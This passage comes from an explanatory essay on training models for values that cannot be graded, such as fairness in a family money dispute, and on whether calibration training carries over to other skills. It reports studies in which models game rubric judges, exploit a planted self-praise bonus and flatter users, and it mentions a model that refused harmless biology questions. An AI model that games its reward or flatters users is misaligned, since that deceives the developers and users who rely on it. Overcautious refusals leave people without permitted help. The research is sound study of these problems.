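where $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ was a mark from 0 to 4 given by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge looked at whether the reasoning was consistent with moral duties, how good it was and whether it supported the chosen action, and took off marks for attempts to game the score. The emphasis on duties is itself a choice, since another developer could reward attention to consequences. Singh acknowledges that nobody checked the judge against human moral judgements.

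The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, became much harder to talk out of ethical choices. Training on random marks had no such effect, so the judge's marks contained some useful information. But the model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. The judge can't be the whole explanation for this drop, because accuracy fell just as much in a version that received moral rewards for its actions, with no judge of its reasoning. In a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose slightly.

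Singh lists several ways a model could earn higher marks without reasoning better. It could write more, hedge more or name ethical theories while still choosing the same action. It could also drift toward the judge's own moral views, which a trainer would not notice without human judgements for comparison.

A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but a model can still exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with detailed rubrics. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models regrade the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, the share was between 15% and 28% and didn't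 rise.

In about a third of the mistaken marks, a criterion asked for several things and the judge credited only some of them. In another third, the judge credited something the reply didn't state. Most of the rest came from matching the general topic instead of the exact claim. A judge could easily make any of these mistakes when assessing balance. For example, it could credit a reply for "explaining why the money matters to the sister" just because the reply mentions the sister and the money.

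A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with the stronger judge, AI judges using the rubric chose the trained model over the untrained one, but those judging overall quality without the rubric chose the untrained model. The trained model covered more of the required points but became less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric for family advice could go wrong in the same way, because listing the points a reply should mention is easier than describing how much each should count.

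In these experiments, the judges' true biases were unknown. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted a bias by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever a reply showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Training on medical questions raised a model's score on the HealthBench test from 42.8 to 47.4 when the reward had no planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when the reward included a bonus for self-praise. Models exploited the planted bias in six of eight settings, and did so sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers.

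That last result is a problem for viewpoint balancing. Phrases such as "I can see both sides" probably accompany balanced advice more often than one-sided advice. If a judge scores them slightly too highly, a model would probably learn this early in training.

Developers can make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits randomly chosen criteria at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* also checks for a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, though it warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". A growing gap is good evidence that the model is exploiting the training judge. But if both judges reward replies that praise each party in turn, both scores will rise and no gap will appear.

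### Users' approval

A developer can ask users, instead of judges, to rate replies. User ratings are an especially poor measure of balance in a quarrel, because usually only one party is using the chatbot. A man quarrelling with his sister can give a thumbs-up to advice that favours him, but she never sees that advice and so can't rate it.

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model shows how quickly training on users' approval can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks to the reward, and the new version flattered people so much that the company started to withdraw it within days. By OpenAI's account, its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and the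 company trusted the positive results.

This is a clear case of drift, since public complaints, rather than any fact about the world, led the company to reverse the change. A company that preferred the new tone could have kept it.

### Approval from people who disagree

A trainer can look for replies that people on both sides approve of, instead of asking one party. The best-known experiments used the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in the UK wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose the winner. The members then criticised the statement and the system revised it.

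The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided afterward. Participants' approval seems to depend on whose views the statement includes. In an earlier study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when they generated a statement, and those members were more likely to reject it.

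How a trainer combines the approval of different groups makes a large difference. Suppose supporters of Willa's son and supporters of her daughter rate three possible pieces of advice:

| Advice | Son's supporters who approve | Daughter's supporters who approve | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She should repay everything now." | 95% | 15% | 55% | 15% |
| "She should repay half over two years." | 60% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
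| "You should both be fair to each other." | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 85% |

The average score doesn't distinguish the one-sided advice from the compromise. Rewarding the lower of the two groups' scores favours the compromise, which is the purpose of asking both groups. But the empty third reply scores higher than both on either measure. A trainer could require the advice to name an amount of money, but training could then favour the vaguest reply that names one.

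Later work uses a similar idea on a much larger scale. On the social network X, Community Notes adds a note to a misleading post only if people who usually disagree with each other find the note helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose letting models write notes and training the models on these ratings. They warn that a persuasive but inaccurate note could win approval from both sides. Somebody can at least check the factual claims in such a note, but a recommendation about how to split the family's money contains no factual claim about its own fairness to check.

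The developer also has to choose the groups. A model that pleases both Democrats and Republicans may still ignore a disagreement between young and old, or between rich and poor. And if a small group approves of almost nothing, a rule based on the lowest approval gives that group nearly a veto, and the developer can't determine from the facts which groups deserve that power.

### The same request from both sides

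Some developers test whether their models treat opposing political views alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it. A model judge checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the chatbot refuses either request. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related test of about 500 prompts, with several versions for each topic, ranging from liberal to conservative.

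In Anthropic's check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, acting as judges, gave the same verdict on 92% of pairs, while human raters agreed with each other on 85%. The models' closer agreement doesn't mean they are more accurate.

Some of these tests' measurements are close to ground truth, because a program can count refusals and compare the lengths of the two replies without human judgment. But two equally shallow essays would pass, and so would two equally brief refusals if the measure only compares them. Equal treatment can also be unfair when one side of a dispute has far better evidence. The tests use opposing pairs, but many disputes have more than two sides. According to *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025), researchers don't yet understand how to evaluate the range of perspectives that models display.

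The same approach could help detect flattery in private disputes. A trainer could present the same facts about the quarrel twice, once as if the son were asking and once as if the daughter were. Suppose the model tells the son to ask for 8,000 of the 10,000 dollars and tells the daughter to offer 2,000. The answers differ by 6,000 dollars, though only the person asking has changed. If the question is what a fair repayment would be, at least one answer must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing the right amount. This would provide verifiable feedback on part of a question about values. The check would catch a model that always sides with the user, but it would miss one that always sides with the older child.

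### Surprisingly common answers

Economists and psychologists have also looked for ways to reward honest opinions when nobody can check them. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Prelec proposed asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? A person's answer then earns a higher score if it is more common than people predicted. If a share $x$ of people give an answer and the average prediction (a geometric mean) is $y$, everyone who gave that answer scores

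$$\ln\frac{x}{y}$$

A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that people have a reason to make them carefully.

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a piece of advice is fair to the sister. Forty say it is, although the average prediction was that 25% would, so each of them scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)$, or 0.47. The other 60 say it is unfair, compared with an average prediction of 75%, so each of them scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)$, or −0.22. A trainer who used these scores to choose a verdict would therefore side with the minority.

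This can work because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. People who find the advice fair usually expect that view to be more common than people who find it unfair do. Each person should therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that, in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, each person maximises their expected score by answering honestly if everyone else does.

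The method can also pick out knowledge that most people lack. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of Philadelphia, which many people wrongly think is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than people predicted. In the family quarrel, a few raters might notice that one child is bullying the other and expect most raters to miss it. The method could then pick their verdict for the same reason.

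But the method can also reward a shared error. Suppose most raters mistake length for balance, and a long reply omits that the sister has lost her job. If 70% call it fair and the average prediction was 55%, each rater who called it fair scores $\ln(0.70/0.55)$, or 0.24. The 30% who noticed the omission each score $\ln(0.30/0.45)$, or −0.41. The formula uses only the answers and the predictions, so it would give the same scores if the surprisingly common answer were right.

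Using models as raters could make this worse, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. If they also predicted each other's answers perfectly, $x$ would equal $y$ for every answer and all the scores would be zero, whether the raters were right or wrong. The scores also wouldn't change if every rater swapped "fair" and "unfair" in both their answers and their predictions.

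## Does training the graded skills improve the ungraded ones?

A developer who can't grade how fairly a model treats Willa's children could grade its confidence on factual questions and hope that this training also makes it fairer. If wise reasoning rests on one shared ability, such as noticing that one's current view could be wrong, practice on factual questions might help even where nobody can check the answer. Daphne needs that ability to doubt her diagnosis, and Willa needs it to wonder whether she is favouring one child.

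The rival view is that people and models learn each skill separately. A woman can know how good she is at chess but not how she comes across in an argument. On this view, practice at judging her trivia answers would help her only with trivia and perhaps similar quizzes.

The skills could also be separate but share some parts. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of case, a colleague is right 80% of the time, and asking the colleague is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 5 percentage points. A model that believes it is right 95% of the time will answer these cases itself. If calibration training corrects that belief to 60%, the model should start asking the colleague, although it has learned nothing new about deference. But it can't work out from its own confidence how reliable the colleague is, or how much a sister's hardship should count against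 her brother's claim.

The model would also have to act on its better estimate. Liu and colleagues report that language models have a limited ability to predict their own success, and that these predictions generally don't lead to reliable changes of strategy. As of their July 2026 survey, they knew of no work on whether a single mechanism underlies metacognition in language models. They cite early evidence from one study that models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones varies by subject.

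### What models learn from predicting their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what calibration training teaches. They gave ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written reasoning, so they mostly either knew an answer or didn't.

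The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each multiple-choice question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained extra parameters and a simple readout to predict this number before the model answered. The test questions came from categories left out of training. For example, models trained on subjects such as biology and law were tested on history, philosophy and computer science.

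Before training, the confidence models stated in words had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, confidence measured by a readout had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test questions. Part of this gain may come from the switch from words to a readout.

One candidate was accuracy itself. Another was output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others, whether or not that option is right. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_k$, it is

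$$C = 1 + \frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain to choose a particular one. If a model gives one of four options a 97% probability and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On the medical test questions, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

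To find out why, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets. The table shows the correlation between confidence and accuracy minus the correlation between confidence and consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy correlation minus consistency correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

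Confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions only when the model had trained on similar questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training questions included multiplication by longer numbers. Across individual questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency (a correlation of 0.49).

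The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. On academic subjects and medicine, they eventually tracked accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy on the test questions. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to looking inward at how settled one's opinion is, and accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model succeed and fail on particular topics.

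The signal that transferred is useful because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer. But a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and the signal doesn't distinguish them.

When a question has no right answer, such as whether Willa's daughter should repay her brother, a model is also more likely to give some replies than others, so it has a level of consistency to report. Calibration training might therefore teach it to say it is unsure when it could easily have given different advice. But a model that always sides with the older child would be perfectly consistent, and would probably report high confidence in its biased advice.

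The study didn't test whether training the graded skills improves the ungraded ones. The researchers trained the added parameters only to predict accuracy, and the network could no longer answer questions with those parameters switched on. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether better self-knowledge changes a model's advice. RLCR trains one model to answer and to state its confidence. Its calibration gains extended to six unfamiliar datasets, but all of those had answer keys. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might learn something more general.

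### Confidence training in people

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that confidence training carries over in people. The 61 participants judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight training sessions, 29 of them earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The other 32 earned points for judging smaller differences in brightness. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone's accuracy at about 75%.

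The group that received feedback on confidence improved its calibration score, while the other group's score fell. The improvement was similar on a memory test that nobody had trained on, in which participants picked the image they had seen before.

But the score depends on average confidence as well as discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The formula treated the four confidence ratings as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A person who is right 75% of the time and always gives a rating of 2 scores 0.64 on average, where 1 is perfect. If she always gives a rating of 3 instead, she scores 0.81. Her discrimination is no better, but the same change would raise her score on any task of similar difficulty, including a memory test.

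Carpenter and colleagues analyzed the two components separately and found that both had risen on the brightness task. Average confidence jumped in the first training session, while discrimination seemed to climb more slowly. Simulations suggested that raising everyone's confidence alone would have lowered the discrimination measure, so the researchers concluded that the gain in discrimination was real. On the memory test, the evidence for transfer was equivocal for each component taken separately. Participants' discrimination on that test was already high, which left less room for improvement.

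They also found no sign that the people who improved most on brightness improved most on memory. If training had strengthened a single ability, the two gains would probably have been correlated, though 29 people are too few to rule out a link.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted even the gain on the trained task. They noted that the initial session had offered no reward for good performance, so people might have rated their confidence differently once points were at stake. The training also changed what the ratings meant. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so people would naturally use the lowest rating to mean a 50% chance, but the training rules treated it as 0%, or certainty of being wrong. This gave participants a reason to give higher ratings immediately, and using less of the scale can artificially raise the measure of discrimination.

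Their reanalysis of the original data supported this suspicion. Between the first training session and the final test, the trained group's discrimination did not improve significantly more than the control group's. Most of the change happened abruptly at the start of training, before people had much chance to learn.

Rouy and colleagues then ran a preregistered replication with rewards in every session and the lowest rating set at 50%. The data were about six times more probable if training had no effect on discrimination than if it had one, which they call moderate evidence. The sample was small because their stopping rule ended recruitment after 18 people, and they reused the original control group. The replication is still a good reason to doubt that the training improved discrimination. It casts less doubt on the original finding that the overall score carried over, but that finding could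 reflect a change in how people used the scale rather than deeper insight.

*The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), a much larger study, also found changes in average confidence without better discrimination. In it, 443 people judged whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os, and about half learned after each trial whether they had been right. They received no feedback on their confidence, so this is a less direct test of confidence training.

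Feedback did not improve discrimination, even in a second experiment with 3,500 trials over seven days, but it helped people choose a suitable average level of confidence. With feedback, people who were better at the task tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.27), whereas without it there was no relationship (0.01). Everyone in the first experiment then did an almost identical task with red and blue circles and no feedback. The correlation in the group that had received feedback earlier was 0.00, so the benefit did not transfer from letters to colours.

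Some evidence for a shared ability comes from studies that don't involve training. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* reports that both average confidence and discrimination draw partly on resources common to different tasks and partly on resources specific to each. But a correlation between abilities doesn't mean that practising one improves the other.

Research on training in related mental skills, such as working memory and impulse suppression, has also had mixed results. According to the review *Metacognition*, one meta-analysis of studies with children found that training one skill improved that skill but not the others, while another, of studies with adults, found broader gains. Most meta-analyses of such training found only weak, short-lived effects on cognitive control.

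### Arguing with oneself over a puzzle

Rewarding correct answers can also strengthen a habit that nobody graded. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, with related ordinary chat models. Across 8,262 problems, another model labelled each piece of reasoning for signs of internal conversation, such as asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, and reconciling conflicting views.

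After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, perspective shifts were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its chat counterpart, and reconciliation was 19 points more common. For QwQ-32B, the corresponding differences were 38 and 34 points. DeepSeek-R1 also did both more often on harder problems.

These models had gone through a lot of training, so we can't tell from the comparison which part produced the habit. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained small open models to identify misinformation and to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A player who has to reach 24 with 5, 7 and 11 might add them, get 23, and then find that 5 × 7 − 11 works. The researchers rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Even so, self-questioning and shifts of perspective became more frequent in a base model's output.

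The habit seems to help with such problems. Models that first learned from examples of conversational reasoning improved faster than those that learned from monologues, especially early in training. In another experiment, strengthening an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise made a model's reasoning more accurate.

This supports the earlier suggestion that facts can train a skill indirectly when the skill helps with graded tasks. The base model had presumably been trained on many human arguments, so the later training may have strengthened an existing habit more than it created a new one. The habit also lasts only while it helps with the graded task. In the theory-of-mind training described earlier, the smaller models almost stopped writing out their reasoning once they could get the answers without it.

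The "perspectives" in these debates also differ from Willa's children. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." Both sides of that argument serve the same goal of identifying the molecule, so the model can discard a side once it turns out to be wrong. But if the brother wins the argument about repayment, his sister still has no job and still has a claim to be considered.

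Suppose a model has debated the quarrel thoroughly and correctly predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well each option would serve each sibling. Full repayment would give the son 10 and the daughter 1, and half repayment would give them 6 each. If their interests count equally, half repayment is better, by 12 to 11. If the son's interests count double because he made the loan in good faith, full repayment is better, by 21 to 18. Puzzle training might help the model find these options and check its predictions, but Countdown doesn't reward one set of weights over another.

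A model that has practised arguing until one side is proved wrong might even learn the unhelpful habit of looking for a winner in a family quarrel. It would also be supplying the sister's side itself, and in experiments by Eyal and colleagues, imagining another person's perspective did not make people better at predicting that person's views.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these studies tested whether calibration training changes how a model defers, takes another person's perspective or balances interests on questions without answers. Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment. They would train several copies of one model on the same factual questions with different rewards, then test the copies on skills that the rewards didn't cover.

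| Copy | Reward | What it should learn about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one | Nothing in particular |
| Shuffled | Correctness, minus a Brier penalty that uses the result of a different, randomly chosen question | To state its average success rate every time |
| Calibrated | Correctness, minus the ordinary Brier penalty | To state a confidence that fits each question |

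The shuffled copy addresses the problem that complicates the human studies. Its reward is $a - (q - a')^2$, which is the RLCR formula with the stated confidence $q$ scored against $a'$, the result for the other question. Since $a'$ is unrelated to the current question, the best confidence to state is the model's average accuracy. This copy should therefore become less overconfident without getting better at recognising its own mistakes. If the calibrated copy did better than the shuffled one on a new skill, lower average confidence alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

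To test deference, the researchers could give each copy advice from experts with known records, some better than the model's and some worse. A copy that simply deferred more often would then gain on some questions and lose on others. To test perspective-taking, they could show each copy one person's account of a real disagreement and have it predict the other person's answers to a questionnaire.

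Balance is harder to test. The researchers could reuse the previous section's flattery check and measure how much each copy's recommended repayment depended on which sibling was asking. They would need human judges, ideally ones who sympathise with different siblings, to assess other aspects of balance. The calibrated copy would probably sound more tentative, which judges could mistake for fairness, so the researchers should have the replies rewritten in equally confident language before the judges rate them.

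If the calibrated copy did better than the shuffled one on all three skills, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. If it did better only on deference, that would suggest the skills share only some parts, since deference depends directly on knowing one's own chance of being right. If the calibrated and shuffled copies improved equally over the copy trained on correctness alone, the likely cause would be a general drop in confidence.

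If nothing improved, the skills might be separate, or the tests might be too crude to detect a change. To check that the tests can detect an improvement, the researchers would need to train more copies directly on each new skill. They would also have to repeat the experiment with several base models and several training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance.

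## Do separately trained models agree more on the graded skills?

If facts make skills converge, chatbots from different developers should become more alike in judging their own answers, which training can grade, than in weighing people's interests. Published test results allow a rough comparison between developers, and they fit this prediction only partly. Leading models still differ widely in how they respond when they don't know an answer, and models sometimes agree closely on questions that facts can't settle.

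### Confidence on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions with short, checkable answers. Models state their confidence in each answer. In autumn 2026, the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. Calibration error here is the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

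| Accuracy | Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Range of calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 69 to 89 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 34 to 82 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 20 to 57 |

Calibration error falls as accuracy rises, but most of this improvement could come from models getting more answers right while staying just as confident. From the bottom group to the top one, average accuracy rises by 35 points and average error falls by the same amount. A model that always reported 86% confidence would have errors of about 80 and 45 at those two levels of accuracy, almost exactly the averages in the table.

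The models don't clearly become more alike either. The weakest ones have similar errors because nearly all of them answered with very high confidence and were nearly always wrong. In the top group, ten of the eleven errors lie between 38 and 57, so these models are about as similar to each other as the weakest ones are, and their errors are still far from zero. The eleventh model has an error of only 20, with an accuracy of 46.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy (46.4%) but an error of 51, according to a version of the table in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

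Calibration can also vary a lot within one company. Scale AI reported an average confidence of 93% for OpenAI's o1, which got 8% of the questions right, 55% for the later o3, which got 20% right, and 77% for o4-mini, which got 18% right. For these models, accuracy plus calibration error is within 3 points of average confidence, so the same sum can be used to roughly estimate the confidence of newer models. This gives about 81% for GPT-5 Pro and 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's models therefore seem to have become much less confident with o3 and then more confident again. Accuracy also rose, so some of the extra confidence was justified, but GPT-5.4 Pro still got only 44% right.

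The exam probably exaggerates overconfidence. Its makers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could look overconfident. The research group FutureHouse also estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, as the entry *Humanity's Last Exam* notes. But these faults affect every model, so they don't easily explain a 31-point gap between two models with the same accuracy.

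### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model's score on the AA-Omniscience benchmark is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so subtracting the score from its accuracy gives the percentage it answered wrongly. The table shows this percentage for five models. The first three use figures that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026, and the last two use figures from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the calculation uses its score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11% instead. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

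| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

The first three models know almost the same amount about these subjects, but one gives far fewer wrong answers than the other two. Models differed in the same way when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both right 39% of the time, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%.

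The ranking of developers has also changed. At launch, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates all came from Anthropic, led by Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In October 2026 the two lowest came from Google, with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Anthropic's most accurate model was at about 69%. Part of this change depends on which models one compares. Haiku is a small model, and when a model answers more questions correctly, the questions that remain are harder. But Google's rate fell by almost half between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy hardly changed.

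### Why a gradable skill can stay apart

One likely reason is that developers don't train much on the grade. Methods such as RLCR can greatly reduce calibration error, but checking a model's confidence against the facts doesn't change that confidence unless developers include the result in the reward.

Developers may also want their models to answer at different levels of confidence. Suppose a single model could run with either a high or a low threshold for answering. With the high threshold, it behaves like Gemini 4 Carbon, answering 63 questions in 100 and getting 59 right. With the low one, it behaves like Claude Fable 5.1, answering 90 and getting 68 right. About 35% of the 27 extra answers are right, which is plausible for questions on which a model is unsure, so the two records could come from models with equal knowledge and equal insight into it. By the rule that links penalties to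 thresholds, Claude Fable 5.1 does better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point.

Two models' published hallucination rates could differ because their developers tolerate different amounts of risk, or because the models differ in how well they spot their own mistakes. The rates don't separate these causes, so they can't show that the skill itself has failed to converge. A researcher could test for convergence by making both models answer every question and state a confidence, then comparing their discrimination, which is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If both did equally well, the skill would have converged even though the developers' tolerance for risk had not.

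### Trade-offs between values

For skills without a grade, the best comparison between developers is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). A model specification, or spec, is a developer's document setting out how its models should behave. To find situations that specs handle badly, the researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

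Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible replies, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed every model's reply on that scale. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000.

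The larger figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because twelve models form 66 pairs. If each pair disagreed on only 2% of scenarios, independently of the others, about 74% of scenarios would still contain at least one disagreement, close to the share Zhang and colleagues found. The figure of 70,000 is better evidence, but the researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict and rewrote many of them so that the user already leaned strongly to one side. Some differences also concern safety rules. For example, Claude 4 Opus had an extra filter that made it refuse harmless biology questions. Claude 4 Opus was also both one of the models tested and the scorer.

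The patterns by developer are harder to dismiss. For many of 26 broad categories of value, the models differed clearly by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini models emotional depth. One would expect this if each company's data, judges and spec had shaped its models' values in a particular way. But for some values, such as business effectiveness, there was no clear difference between companies, even though certain models expressed the value 4.5 times as often as others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers gave these values less attention in training.

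Models covered by the same document can still disagree. OpenAI's five models all come under its published spec, yet after removing near-duplicates the researchers found 26,295 scenarios on which those five disagreed strongly. In a sample of these, all five replies failed a check against the spec in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 1.1% of scenarios picked at random. The researchers blame contradictions and vague wording in the spec. In a case about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the instruction to be objective didn't determine which was right.

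The studies of values and the studies of confidence use different scales, so they don't show that models agree less about values. To put both on a common scale, researchers could divide the typical difference between two developers' models by the typical difference between two runs of the same model for each skill. A ratio near 1 would mean that switching developers changes the answers about as much as rerunning the same model.

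### Agreement without a fact

Some evidence points the other way, with models giving similar replies even when a request has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to measure similarity. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising".

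A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% were above 0.8. Two slogans for the same phone case share a topic, a length and a tone even if their ideas differ, so the lower figures in *Artificial Hivemind* are about what one would expect from models with nothing special in common. However, the same-request pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

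Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. They collected 750 replies from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of replies, and a sculptor, the next most common comparison, appeared in 18.4% (some replies offered several metaphors). Replies about time varied less than replies about most of the other eleven topics they tried. Still, models from three competing companies mostly used the same image, even though no fact makes it more correct than the alternatives.

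Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest that developers may share sources of data, or that text written by some models may have been used to train others. Judges could contribute too. The researchers collected ratings from 25 people for each example and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on replies where people's tastes differed. If developers train against judges that score only one kind of good answer highly, their models could all learn to give that kind.

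A metaphor isn't a moral judgement, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) examines preferences more directly. It gave models many choices between outcomes and tested whether their answers fitted a single consistent ranking. More capable models gave more consistent answers. The paper also reports that different models' preferences grow more alike with scale, which would count against the idea that values drift apart while capabilities converge.

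Consistency alone wouldn't count against it, since two models can each be perfectly consistent and hold opposite preferences. The growing similarity between models is a better objection, but it has several possible causes. Larger models usually absorb more of the same public text and learn its common opinions more exactly. A developer who trained an equally large model on very different text might get very different preferences. Choosing between two short descriptions is also very different from advising a family, where a model has to identify the competing claims before it can rank them.

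### Shared mistakes

Models can also agree on factual questions for reasons other than the facts, and shared mistakes are the clearest sign of this. If two models picked at random among three wrong options on a multiple-choice question, they would choose the same one a third of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

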